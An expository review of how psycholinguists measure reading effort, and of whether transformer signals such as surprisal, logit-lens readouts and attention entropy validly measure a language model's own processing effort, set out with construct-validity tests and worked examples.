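# Measuring processing effort inside language models with the tools of reading research

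## How effort is measured in human readers, and what a transformer computes

Psycholinguistics is the branch of psychology that studies how people produce and understand language. Much of it depends on measuring processing effort, meaning the work a reader does on a word or sentence beyond what an easy one needs. Researchers can't observe that work directly, so they infer it from how long the reader's eyes rest on a word, how soon the reader presses a key, and how the brain's electrical activity changes after the word appears.

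Researchers now try to predict these recordings from language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Such a prediction needs a linking hypothesis, a stated rule that connects a quantity in the model to a human measurement. One example is that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. If the rule holds, the model quantity tracks human effort, but this doesn't show that the model used more processing effort on the words people found hard. Testing that requires some knowledge of what the model does with each word.

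### Looking time as evidence of effort

A reader's eyes stop at one point in the text, in what researchers call a fixation, and then jump to another, in a saccade. *Eye movements and attention in reading, scene perception, and visual search* (Rayner, 2009) gives the average fixation in silent reading as 225 to 250 milliseconds and the average saccade as seven to nine letters. Both vary widely, with some fixations lasting 50 milliseconds and others more than 600. The eyes take in new information only during fixations and see sharply only in the central two degrees of vision, so a reader has to keep moving them to see the next words clearly. About 10 to 15 percent of a skilled reader's saccades go backwards.

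The case for treating these pauses as a record of effort owes most to Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter. *Real Reading Behavior*, by Thibadeau, Just and Carpenter, describes the eye movements of 14 undergraduates who read 15 short passages from *Newsweek* and *Time*. The students glanced briefly at some words and paused on others for a second or two, and the three researchers took the longer pauses to reflect a need for more computation. Just and Carpenter's full theory, published in 1980, rested on two assumptions. Kliegl, Olson and Davidson (1982) summarise them in *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* in order to attack them. The immediacy assumption is that a reader completes all the processing of a word while looking at it, and the eye-mind assumption is that a reader processes only the word under the eyes. If both were strictly true, the time spent looking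 at a word would equal the time taken to process it. The theory fit the data well. Its variables accounted for 72 percent of the variance in average looking times, with each extra syllable adding about 52 milliseconds.

Keith Rayner's review of two decades of research, *Eye movements in reading and information processing* (1998), put the idea in a form that most later work could accept. Eye movements reflect moment-to-moment mental processing, and a word's frequency and predictability strongly affect how long people look at it. This claim is weaker than the strict version, which equates looking time with processing time and fails in several ways.

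Readers fixate about 85 percent of content words but only about 35 percent of function words such as "the" and "of", according to Rayner, and only about a quarter of words two or three letters long. A skipped word gets a looking time of zero, even though the reader has very probably identified it during the previous fixation. Looking time can also overstate the effort spent on long words, which often get a second fixation merely because the first landed near an edge. Kliegl and colleagues describe a simulation that scattered fixations half at random over a text, with realistic jump lengths but no language processing. Longer words still collected more looking time, and averaging over simulated readers exaggerated the effect. The correlation between word length and looking time was .47 with two simulated readers and .77 with eight. Some of Just and Carpenter's word-length effect may therefore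 have come from the space that long words take up on the page.

Readers also begin processing a word before they look directly at it. In the experiments that established this, the screen first shows a different word or a string of letters in the target word's place. The target replaces it during the saccade towards that position, when the reader cannot see the change. Readers who could see the correct letters beforehand spend 30 to 50 milliseconds less on the word. This benefit shrinks or disappears when the preceding word is hard, so the difficulty of one word affects the time spent on the next.

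Readers can also continue processing a word after moving on to the next. A word's effect on the time spent on later words is called spillover, and early evidence for it was mixed. Just, Carpenter and Woolley (1982), in *Paradigms and Processes in Reading Comprehension*, found almost none in their eye-movement data. The previous word's length and frequency explained 0.4 percent of the variance in looking time, while the current word's explained 23.8 percent. Rayner nevertheless lists spillover as one reason no eye measure is a perfect estimate, and researchers now routinely correct for it.

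Readers' minds can also wander while their eyes keep moving along the lines, and the recording looks much like one of attentive reading. Researchers usually guard against this with comprehension questions. In *The Natural Stories corpus*, Futrell, Gibson and colleagues (2020) asked six questions after each story and excluded every reading with fewer than five correct answers, which removed 9 percent of the readings. This check catches people who took in little of a story, but not a lapse of two sentences.

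### The measures

Six measures recur in the research that compares readers with language models.

| Measure | Definition | Rough time scale |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on a word | 225–250 ms |
| Gaze duration | Sum of all fixations on a word before the eyes first leave it | 200–330 ms |
| Total reading time | Sum of all fixations on a word, return visits included | Gaze duration plus roughly 250 ms per return fixation |
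| Self-paced reading time | Time from the key press that reveals a word to the press that reveals the next | Around 460 ms in an early laboratory study |
| Maze response time | Time to pick the word that continues the sentence from two candidates | Commonly half a second to a second |
| N400 | Size of a negative swing in the brain's electrical potential after a word | Peak about 400 ms after the word appears |

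The range for gaze duration depends partly on whether analysts count skipped words as zero or leave them out. Just and colleagues report a mean of 239 milliseconds with skipped words counted as zero and 327 milliseconds for fixated words only.

Self-paced reading is cheap because it needs no eye tracker. In the version that Just and colleagues introduced, dashes replace every letter of the passage. Each key press uncovers one word and covers the previous one again, so readers can't skip ahead or look back. They read more slowly this way, but their times broadly resemble those of natural reading, with longer pauses on long words, rare words, new topics and the ends of sentences. Word by word, the times correlated with gaze duration at .57, so the two measures are fairly similar but far from interchangeable.

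In the Maze task, a reader sees two candidates for each word, only one of which continues the sentence sensibly, and has to choose before going on. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, expect the task to capture the whole processing of a word, because the forced choice lets less of that processing spill over onto later words. The drawback is that the task differs from ordinary reading.

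The N400 is a voltage recorded with electrodes on the scalp, and it is larger when a word fits its context badly. For one of their datasets, Kuribayashi and colleagues averaged the signal at the central electrodes between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appeared. By the time the N400 peaks, someone reading normally has usually looked away from the word. Gaze duration may therefore miss the processing that the N400 reflects, and there is no reason to expect one model quantity to predict both equally well.

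### The standard analysis

Long words and rare words take longer to read. Since long words tend to be rare, and rare words tend to be hard to predict, a raw correlation between a model signal and reading time is hard to interpret. The standard remedy is to compare regressions with and without the signal.

The analyst first assembles one number per word, usually the average time over all readers. The baseline regression then predicts that number from properties that have nothing to do with the model: the length and frequency of the word itself, and the length and frequency of the previous word or two, to absorb spillover. The second regression adds the signal:

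time(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁ · length(*t*) + *b*₂ · frequency(*t*) + (the same terms for words *t*−1 and *t*−2) + *c* · signal(*t*) + error

Kuribayashi and colleagues use this design with surprisal as the signal, and keep the surprisal of the two previous words in both regressions. Finally, the analyst compares how well the two regressions fit, usually by log-likelihood. This is the logarithm of the probability that a fitted regression assigns to the observed times, and it rises as the errors shrink. The gain from adding the signal, often written ΔLL, is the signal's predictive power for reading times.

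To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose readers see four versions of the sentence "For lunch she packed a …", each with a different last word. The earlier words are identical, so the calculation needs no controls for them, and it leaves out word frequency for simplicity. The signal is a model quantity that equals 2 for the expected words and 6 for the odd ones.

| Last word | Letters | Signal | Time (ms) | Baseline prediction | Prediction with signal |
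|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cake | 4 | 2 | 220 | 230 | 215 |
| gong | 4 | 6 | 240 | 230 | 245 |
| sandwich | 8 | 2 | 250 | 270 | 255 |
| mandolin | 8 | 6 | 290 | 270 | 285 |

The best baseline is 190 milliseconds plus 10 per letter. Its errors are 10, 10, 20 and 20 milliseconds, and their squares sum to 1,000. With the signal included, the best equation is 160 milliseconds plus 10 per letter plus 7.5 per unit of signal. Every error falls to 5 milliseconds, and the squares sum to 100. For ordinary regression on *n* words, the gain in log-likelihood is *n*/2 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two sums. With four words, that is 2 × ln 10, or about 4.6. The same improvement over 400 words would give a gain of 460, so raw gains from corpora of different sizes are not comparable.

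An equation with three coefficients can fit almost any data from only four words. Adding a predictor to a regression, even a column of random numbers, never makes it fit its own data worse. Careful studies therefore score the equations on words left out of the fitting, where a useless predictor can lower the score. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, hold back a portion of each dataset. Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026), in *Probing for Reading Times*, divide theirs into ten parts and test on each in turn.

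Two weaknesses remain. The first is that predictors overlap. When Kliegl and colleagues entered the number of syllables first, it explained 32 percent of the variance in gaze duration, and word frequency added 12. When they entered frequency first, it explained 33 percent, and syllables added only 5. A coefficient such as "52 milliseconds per syllable" thus depends on which other variables are in the equation, and a model signal is credited only with the variance that the chosen controls leave unexplained. The second weakness is how the regression handles spillover. Adding terms for the previous two words assumes that delayed effects arrive in whole-word steps, whereas comprehension runs in continuous time. Shain and colleagues replace the linear regression with a neural network that estimates how a word affects reading any number of milliseconds later. Their method fits better but is harder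 to interpret, and most comparisons of model signals still use linear regression.

### The corpora

These effects are small. In the self-paced reading data of Futrell and colleagues, reading time rises by about 4 milliseconds for each extra letter. Detecting effects of that size takes many observations, and the field now relies on a few shared datasets.

| Corpus | Text | Readers and task |
|---|---|---|
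| Natural Stories | 10 English stories, 485 sentences, 10,245 words | 181 readers, self-paced reading; 95 readers, Maze |
| Dundee | British newspaper editorials, 2,368 sentences, 51,501 tokens; also a French part | 10 readers of the English part, 20 in all, eye-tracking |
| Provo | 55 English passages | 84 readers, eye-tracking |
| MECO | 12 encyclopedic texts, in 22 languages | 1,189 native speakers, eye-tracking |
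| UCL | 361 English sentences from novels | Self-paced reading; eye-tracking of 43 readers on 205 of the sentences; N400 |

The eye-tracking figures for Provo, MECO and UCL come from *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey by Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026). The Maze figure comes from *Word Frequency and Predictability Dissociate in Naturalistic Reading*.

Ordinary prose contains few of the constructions that best distinguish theories of comprehension, so Futrell and colleagues edited the Natural Stories texts to include many rare ones while keeping them fluent. UCL consists of isolated sentences, so researchers cannot use it to study effects that build up over a paragraph. MECO is the main resource for checking whether a result in English holds in other languages. Analysts also prepare the same data differently, which can cause small disagreements between studies of one corpus. *Comparison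 of Structural Parsers and Neural Language Models as Surprisal Estimators* takes the logarithm of the Natural Stories reading times before fitting, while Tsipidi and colleagues leave their reading times in milliseconds.

### What a transformer does with a word

A transformer begins by cutting the text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word may be several. Human reading times are measured per word, so researchers have to combine the values for each word's tokens. Tsipidi and colleagues, like most others, add up the surprisals of a word's tokens, and they average the tokens' internal vectors.

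A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that reading researchers still use heavily. The model then passes the vector through a stack of layers, 12 in GPT-2 Small. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector after any layer is the sum of the starting vector and all updates so far. This running total is called the residual stream.

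Each layer makes two updates. One comes from attention heads, the only parts of the network that move information between tokens. For the current token, a head computes a score for every token up to and including the current one, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

weight(*t*, *j*) = exp(*s*ₜⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ₜₖ)

Here *s*ₜⱼ measures how well a "query" vector computed from token *t* matches a "key" vector computed from token *j*. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then mixes information from the three tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer, each with its own learned scoring rule. The layer's other update comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately.

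Before each of these steps, the model normalises the vector. GPT-2 subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers, divides by their standard deviation and applies learned scaling factors. Doubling every number in the vector would leave the next component's input almost unchanged, so the vector's direction affects that component much more than its length does.

After the last layer, the model normalises once more and multiplies the vector by a large matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token:

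*p*(next token) = softmax(*W* · norm(*h*_last) + *b*)

where *h*_last is the residual stream after the last layer, *W* is the output matrix and *b* a constant term that some models omit. Surprisal comes straight from this distribution.

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this same output step to the residual stream of an earlier layer, skipping the layers after it. This gives next-token probabilities at each layer, as though the model had stopped there. Kuribayashi et al. and Tsipidi et al. both use it to compute a separate surprisal for each layer. Training fits the output matrix only to the last layer, so it may not give a meaningful distribution when applied to earlier ones.

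Unlike a human reader, a standard "dense" transformer does the same amount of computation for a predictable token as for a baffling one at the same position. It uses all its layers and practically all its parameters on every token, with roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, performs about 250 million operations per token. Attention adds a smaller amount that grows with the length of the preceding text, reaching about 37 million operations after a thousand tokens. A rare word that splits into three tokens takes three times the arithmetic, but the split depends on the model's vocabulary, not on how hard the sentence is.

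Some models do vary how much they compute. Some networks stop at an early layer when the answer is already clear, a technique Kuribayashi and colleagues discuss as early exits, and models that write out intermediate reasoning can generate more tokens for a harder problem. But a single pass through an ordinary dense model has no equivalent of a reader looking longer at a word, so a measure of the model's effort on a word has to come from the probabilities, attention weights and vectors that the fixed amount of arithmetic produces.

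## What would make a signal a valid measure of a model's effort

A number extracted from a transformer, such as the length of a vector or the spread of a head's attention, may relate to effort in three ways. It may predict human effort, meaning that it improves a regression on reading times or brain responses. It may track how hard the input is for the model, rising where the model predicts badly or answers wrongly. Or it may reflect a process that the model's answer depends on, so that disrupting the process would change the answer. Each of these claims can be true while the other two are false, though they are easy to confuse.

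### Three claims that come apart

Word length is a good predictor of gaze duration, a measure of human reading effort, but it doesn't measure a language model's difficulty or any process inside the model. A transformer receives each token as a number in its vocabulary, without the letters, so it does exactly the same arithmetic for "cake" and "sandwich" if each is a single token. Any link between word length and the model's difficulty comes from word frequency.

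Surprisal can track the model's difficulty and still predict the opposite of how human reading times change. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) found that the surprisal of three sizes of GPT-2 predicted a slight speed-up at that verb instead. The surprisal still accurately records how well GPT-2 predicted the verb. GPT-2's prediction does not depend on the surprisal, because the model produces its probabilities before the verb arrives.

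Massive activations are the reverse case, because the model depends on them but they don't indicate difficulty. They are single numbers in the residual stream with a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) set them to zero in Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, and the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.13 to 8,977. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so 5.13 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among five equally likely tokens. When the researchers instead set the activations to their average over other texts, perplexity stayed at 5.13. The activations are nearly the same whatever the model processes, so they cannot show which inputs are hard.

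### From human reading times to effort in the model

Written out in full, the inference from "this signal fits human reading times" to "this signal measures effort in the model" needs four premises:

1. The signal improves the prediction of human reading times beyond the usual controls.
2. Human reading times reflect human processing effort.
3. The inputs that take people more effort are also harder for the model.
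4. A signal that rises on inputs that are hard for the model reflects extra work the model does on them.

Researchers can check the improvement in prediction directly, but a good fit is weaker evidence than it looks. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in May 2025, the maintainers of the Natural Stories corpus announced that the self-paced reading times in the original release were misaligned with the words by one position. More than 120 papers cite the corpus, and surprisal had fit its reading times well, so nobody had discovered the error from a poor fit. Regressions that include neighbouring words can absorb some of the shift, so the error does not make the old results worthless.

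There is also a mathematical reason for caution. Cotterell (2026), in *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)*, proves that for practically any pattern of reading difficulty, some language model has surprisals that match it. The construction is short. If *d*(*w*) is the difficulty of word *w* in a given context, let the model's probabilities be

*q*(*w*) = exp(−*d*(*w*)) / Σᵥ exp(−*d*(*v*))

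where the sum runs over all possible next words. With three possible words of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the surprisals are 0.41, 1.41 and 2.41. Each surprisal equals the difficulty minus 0.59, and surprisal theory allows for a constant of this kind in each context.

Yoshida and colleagues came close to doing this in practice. They used garden-path sentences, which readers first misinterpret and then have to reanalyze. In "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", most readers assume that the girl did the feeding until they reach "remained" and realize that somebody fed the lamb to her. GPT-2 Small's surprisal accounted for only 7 to 19 percent of the human slowdown, depending on the construction. After the researchers trained the model further on human reading times, its surprisal accounted for 73 to 83 percent on held-out sentences.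 Its fit to readers improved at least fourfold, though the model did the same amount of arithmetic per token.

Average reading times measure human effort well enough once they are corrected for skipping and spillover. The assumption that people and models find the same inputs hard is weaker, as the example of the verb "attacked" showed. People lose track of earlier words. In "the administrator who the nurse who was from the clinic supervised", they slow down at "supervised" because they have to recover "administrator" from memory, and they slow down more when the two words are further apart. A transformer can attend to any earlier token in one step, so distance need not add as much to its effort.

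A signal that tracks human effort may not track the model's difficulty, even if human effort and the model's difficulty do overlap. Suppose the signal correlates .6 with human effort, and human effort correlates .6 with the model's difficulty. The correlation between the signal and the model's difficulty could then lie anywhere from −.28 to 1, so researchers have to measure it using the model's own errors.

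The last premise, that a model does more work on harder inputs, has the least support. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*) tested one version of it on Llama 3.1 models. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the later layers' contributions at later tokens. From these effects they computed a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence. The score should have risen with difficulty if harder problems led to deeper computation, but it stayed flat across the difficulty levels of a mathematics dataset and across questions that required different numbers of linked facts. The test used only 20 problems per level, and small transformers that they trained from scratch on mathematics did use more layers for later steps. Still, researchers cannot assume that a standard pretrained model does more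 processing on harder inputs.

### Similar outputs from different computations

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that models can resemble people equally well but compute their predictions in different ways. They compared GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa, which are similar in size. The first two predict each token from the tokens before it. RoBERTa learned to fill gaps using the words on both sides, so the researchers gave it the beginning of a sentence followed by a gap.

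The human data were sentence completions, not reading times. People finished 3,085 sentences with about 52,000 different endings. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who gave it as an ending. One sentence, about a man who hated bees and feared encountering something, drew "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest". The researchers used the logit lens to read out the probability of each human ending at every layer. The correlation with cloze probability generally rose from layer to layer and peaked at the last layer in all three models. Pythia had the highest correlation, at .45, and RoBERTa fit less well than the other two. The final probabilities of Pythia and GPT-2 correlated with each other at .92.

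The layers in between differed between models. Pythia's probabilities for the human endings climbed gradually, while those of GPT-2 and RoBERTa changed sharply at the last layer. In a second experiment, the researchers used 2,398 sentence beginnings from the Provo corpus and counted how many of each layer's ten top guesses were real words. Pythia's early layers produced very few, and the number climbed until about the tenth of 13 readings. RoBERTa's count started high, fell in the middle layers as word fragments and punctuation replaced words, and then recovered. GPT-2's stayed fairly high, dipped just before the end and rose again. For a sentence about Easter Island's ecosystem, an early layer of Pythia produced mostly strings of brackets, while GPT-2's first reading ranked "the" and "a" at the top.

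Different mechanisms can carry out the same function, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that surprisals from different models are not interchangeable, and that researchers who choose a model for its fit alone have no explanation of why it fits. Someone measuring a model's effort therefore cannot tell from a good fit at the output which process produced it.

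Part of the contrast may come from the logit lens itself. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each use one matrix to turn tokens into vectors and, transposed, to turn vectors back into scores for tokens, while Pythia learns two separate matrices. The logit lens can therefore decode a word from an early GPT-2 vector when it can't from an early Pythia vector, even if the layers are doing similar work. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues suspect this explains Pythia's low start. It can't explain every difference, though, since GPT-2 and RoBERTa each reuse one matrix and still follow different curves.

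### The reply from Marr's levels

Defenders of surprisal theory, the hypothesis that a word's difficulty rises with its surprisal, can accept these findings by appealing to a distinction that the vision scientist David Marr drew in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry them out. An abacus and a pocket calculator match at the computational level because both add, but they differ at the other two. Kuribayashi and colleagues treat surprisal theory as a computational-level explanation, which would make the differences between GPT-2 and Pythia irrelevant to it.

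Futrell, Gibson and Levy (2020), in *Lossy-Context Surprisal*, explain why surprisal theory does not depend on a particular processing mechanism. Suppose a reader assigns probabilities to all possible analyses of a sentence, where each analysis fixes which words come next, and revises them by Bayes' rule. If the next word fits only analyses that together held 1 percent of the probability, these now hold all of it, so each is 100 times as probable as before. The relative entropy, a standard measure of the change from one distribution to another, is then ln 100, or about 4.6, which is also the surprisal of a word with a probability of 0.01. The result is the same whether the analyses are syntactic trees, meanings or vectors, so Futrell and colleagues call the theory "representation-agnostic".

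Cotterell adds that the objection "proves too much", because any measurement of a computational-level theory has to use some algorithm. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues answer that the problem is specific to "black box" models, but according to Cotterell, they give no criterion by which a transformer is a black box and a probabilistic grammar is not.

This reply is a reasonably good defence of surprisal as a theory of human readers, but it doesn't help someone studying the model. If surprisal theory is neutral about mechanism, its success can't support a conclusion about the mechanism inside GPT-2. The derivation describes a reader who revises beliefs about analyses of a sentence, but a network could output the right probabilities without representing any such analyses.

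### What effort can mean when the arithmetic is fixed

The depth-recurrent transformer is one of the models that do vary their arithmetic. It runs the same layers repeatedly and can stop early on a token whose internal state has settled. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) reports that a model with such a rule averaged 4.94 loops and matched the quality of always running eight. In such a model, a researcher can count the loops. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) argues in its survey of such designs that the count must be of layers actually run, because accuracy alone does not show that a network has saved any computation.

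Effort within a single pass of an ordinary transformer needs a definition other than the amount of arithmetic. It could mean the size of a belief update, which is how far a new word shifts the model's probabilities or its internal vectors. A predictable word would shift them little.

Another possibility is conflict between answers. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, asked models for the capital of Illinois, which is Springfield, although Chicago is much larger. At each layer they used the logit lens to compute the log-odds of Springfield over Chicago. If the log-odds fall as low as −2 in a middle layer and end at +3, the model's "change of mind" score is 2, the size of its strongest preference for Chicago. If no layer favours Chicago, the score is zero.

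The same log-odds also show how late a model settles, meaning the layer from which the right answer stays ahead. A model does the same amount of computation whether it settles early or late, but this layer shows how much of that computation it had done before the outcome was stable.

Effort could also mean interference in retrieval. Psychologists who study memory hold that similar words compete when a reader has to retrieve an earlier one. In "the administrator who the nurse supervised", both nouns name people, and a reader at "supervised" has to work out who supervised whom. An attention head that gives the two nouns similar scores will split its weight between them. This resembles the competition in memory, but the split may be necessary for combining information from both nouns.

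Finally, effort could mean the extra tokens a model writes before it answers, each of which takes another pass through the network. Csordás and colleagues point out that written reasoning also lets a model feed intermediate results back in as input, which it cannot do within a single pass. Token count is therefore the most literal measure of effort in an ordinary model, though some tokens may contribute nothing to the answer.

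### Tests borrowed from psychology

Psychologists have long had to measure attributes that nobody can observe. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call such an attribute a construct, and a test has construct validity if the evidence supports treating its score as a measure of that construct. In their example, a test correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. This correlation is enough to justify using the test to predict sweating, but not to show that it measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. Cronbach and Meehl therefore imagine that the test also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. The weak correlation with career aims would be evidence against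 the ambition explanation.

A model signal that fits reading times is like the test that predicts sweating, which is a reasonable place to start. Cronbach and Meehl recall that people first judged temperature by what felt hot, and that scientists came to trust the thermometer over the skin because its readings were more regular and a theory explained them. Researchers could similarly use reading times to find candidate signals, then rely less on reading times once they have evidence from the model itself.

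*The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) sets a stricter standard, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. It is often doubtful whether a human attribute exists in a language model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of anxiety, which in people presupposes a lasting self and bodily consequences of threat. Effort is easier to handle if researchers say which process they mean and then look for it. Five tests follow.

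A signal should first improve predictions beyond what the controls achieve. It has to improve predictions of human data if the claim is about people, or of the model's errors if the claim is about the model's difficulty. In the second case, the controls should include the output probabilities, since a signal from the middle layers may only repeat information already in the output. Hu and colleagues set a demanding baseline of this kind for their human data, using the model's final uncertainty, the rank and log probability of the right answer, that answer's lead over the tempting one, and the interactions among all four.

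The signal should also be independent of confounds such as a word's length, frequency, number of tokens and position in the text. Some signals depend on position by definition. For example, the entropy of an attention head's weights over *n* tokens cannot exceed ln *n*, which is 2.3 for 10 tokens and 6.9 for 1,000, so entropy can rise over the course of a text that gets no harder. Psychologists call the general requirement discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that measures of one construct should correlate more with each other than with measures of something else.

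Controlled manipulation gives stronger evidence about causes. In the garden-path sentence about the girl and the lamb, the experimenter can remove the ambiguity by inserting "who was" before "fed". Because "remained" appears in both versions, neither its length nor its frequency can explain a difference in the signal at that word. The experimenter also needs to confirm that the ambiguous version is harder for the model, since a sentence that misleads people may not mislead a network.

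The signal should behave similarly across model families and sizes. Massive activations don't. Setting them to zero severely degraded LLaMA-2-7B's performance, but when Owen and colleagues did the same in Microsoft's Phi-4, perplexity on the same text rose only from 6.08 to 6.23. A signal may measure something real in one model, but we can't assume it measures the same thing in another.

The last test is to alter the signal's source and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Only this test bears directly on whether the answer depends on the process. If the process is the extra work that hard inputs require, disrupting it should harm performance more on hard inputs than on easy ones. Setting a value to zero shows whether the model needs something there, while setting it to its average removes only the variation between inputs, which is where effort has to lie. In LLaMA-2-7B, setting massive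 activations to zero harms performance, but setting them to their averages does not. Experimenters also need a comparison like the one in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), where setting an equal number of ordinary activations to zero caused no loss of performance. Without it, a collapse in performance might only mean that the intervention had pushed the network into a state it never reaches on real text.

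## Surprisal: effort as unexpectedness

Researchers have tested surprisal against human reading times more often than any other model signal. It needs only *p*, the probability that a model gave to the word that actually came next:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of a word's probability adds one bit. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and a word with a probability of 1/64 has 6. A word that was certain to appear has a surprisal of 0, and surprisal has no upper limit. The natural logarithms used in the previous section give surprisal in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

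Surprisal is easy to confuse with next-word entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next word before it appears. Entropy is the average surprisal of all possible next words, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and ten others 0.01 each. The entropy is only 0.8 bits because one word has most of the probability. That word has a surprisal of 0.15 bits, while each of the other ten has a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Attention entropy is a different quantity, which applies the entropy formula to an attention head's weights over earlier tokens.

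### Why surprisal might measure work

The linguist John Hale proposed in 2001 that a word's difficulty is proportional to its surprisal. Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same rule by supposing that readers spread their belief over all the ways a sentence could turn out, and that the effort lies in redistributing this belief when a new word arrives. Most theories at the time instead attributed difficulty to a scarce resource, usually memory, that complicated sentences use up.

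The previous section gave an example in which the size of this update equalled the word's surprisal, and a short derivation shows why. Let each structure *T* be a complete sentence together with its analysis, and let *P*ₖ(*T*) be the probability a reader gives it after *k* words. When the next word arrives, the reader discards every structure that doesn't have that word in that place and scales up the rest until they sum to one. Before the word arrived, the surviving structures together held a probability of *p*(next word), since that is what the probability of the next word means. Each survivor therefore grows by the same factor:

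*P*ₖ₊₁(*T*) / *P*ₖ(*T*) = 1 / *p*(next word)

Levy measures the size of the update by relative entropy, which averages the logarithm of this ratio over the new probabilities:

Σ *P*ₖ₊₁(*T*) · log [*P*ₖ₊₁(*T*) / *P*ₖ(*T*)] = −log *p*(next word)

Averaging changes nothing, because the ratio is the same for every survivor, and what remains is the surprisal.

The proof holds only if nothing except the word changes the reader's beliefs. If a lamb walks into view just as a listener hears "the", the sight also shifts the probabilities, and those of the remaining interpretations no longer grow by a common factor. Levy also assumes that readers update their beliefs exactly by the laws of probability, and stipulates that relative entropy is the right measure of difficulty. As Yoshida and colleagues explain, the stipulation makes physical sense if the brain represents probabilities as levels of neural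 activation, because a larger change in belief is then a larger change in the brain. Applying this hypothesis about brains to a neural network would need separate evidence.

### The shape and size of the effect

If Levy is right, each extra bit of surprisal should add the same amount of time to reading a word. A simpler theory is that readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they guess wrong. Average reading time would then fall in a straight line as probability rises, and words with probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000 would take practically the same time to read, since readers would almost never guess either. On Levy's theory, the less probable word should take longer because it carries 3.3 more bits of surprisal.

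To choose between these theories, researchers need accurate probabilities for unlikely words, and volunteers can't supply them. If 100 people complete a sentence, usually none of them will produce a continuation with a probability of one in a thousand or one with a probability of one in a million, though the surprisals of the two differ by 10 bits. Smith and Levy (2013), in *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, therefore took their probabilities from a language model based mainly on counts of three-word sequences in a large British corpus. They compared these with the gaze durations of the ten English readers in the Dundee corpus and the self-paced reading times of 35 students. Their regression could fit any smooth curve, but reading time rose in a straight line with surprisal, from near certainty down to a probability of one in a million, a range of about 20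 bits.

In the eye-tracking data, readers slowed down on the surprising word and the one after it. In self-paced reading, the slowdown began only at the next word and lasted for three words. The total slowdown was nearly the same in both tasks. It was at most about 80 milliseconds over the whole range of surprisal, or about 4 milliseconds per bit.

Later work has mostly confirmed that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. Shain and colleagues analysed six English datasets containing over 2.2 million reading times. Times kept rising as a word's probability fell below about 2 percent, where the guessing theory predicts that they level off. Regressions that were linear in surprisal predicted held-out times better than regressions on probability or on other powers of surprisal, and allowing any curve did not significantly improve the predictions. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023),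 in *Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages*, found a linear effect across five language families. They also found that next-word entropy predicts reading times, so readers respond to how uncertain the next word is as well as to how unexpected it turns out to be.

The strongest evidence for the guessing theory came from Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), who wrote their own sentences to control for other influences and found that self-paced reading times were linear in probability. When Shain and colleagues reanalysed the data with probabilities from GPT-2, the results favoured surprisal. Buggy and colleagues (2026) have since repeated the experiment with eye tracking and found a logarithmic effect, which they report in the preprint *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic, Not Linear*. FORRT's public record of replication attempts lists this as the only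 replication so far of Brothers and Kuperberg's paper, *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, and gives its outcome as "failed".

The number of milliseconds that each bit of surprisal adds to reading time varies, though. *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan* (2026) reports a difference of about 118 milliseconds between the least and most surprising words in its data, with reading time rising about 2.1 percent per standard deviation of surprisal. The effect shrank when people did a memory task while reading. The task apparently left them less able to use the context, so the same word in the same sentence can affect the same person differently.

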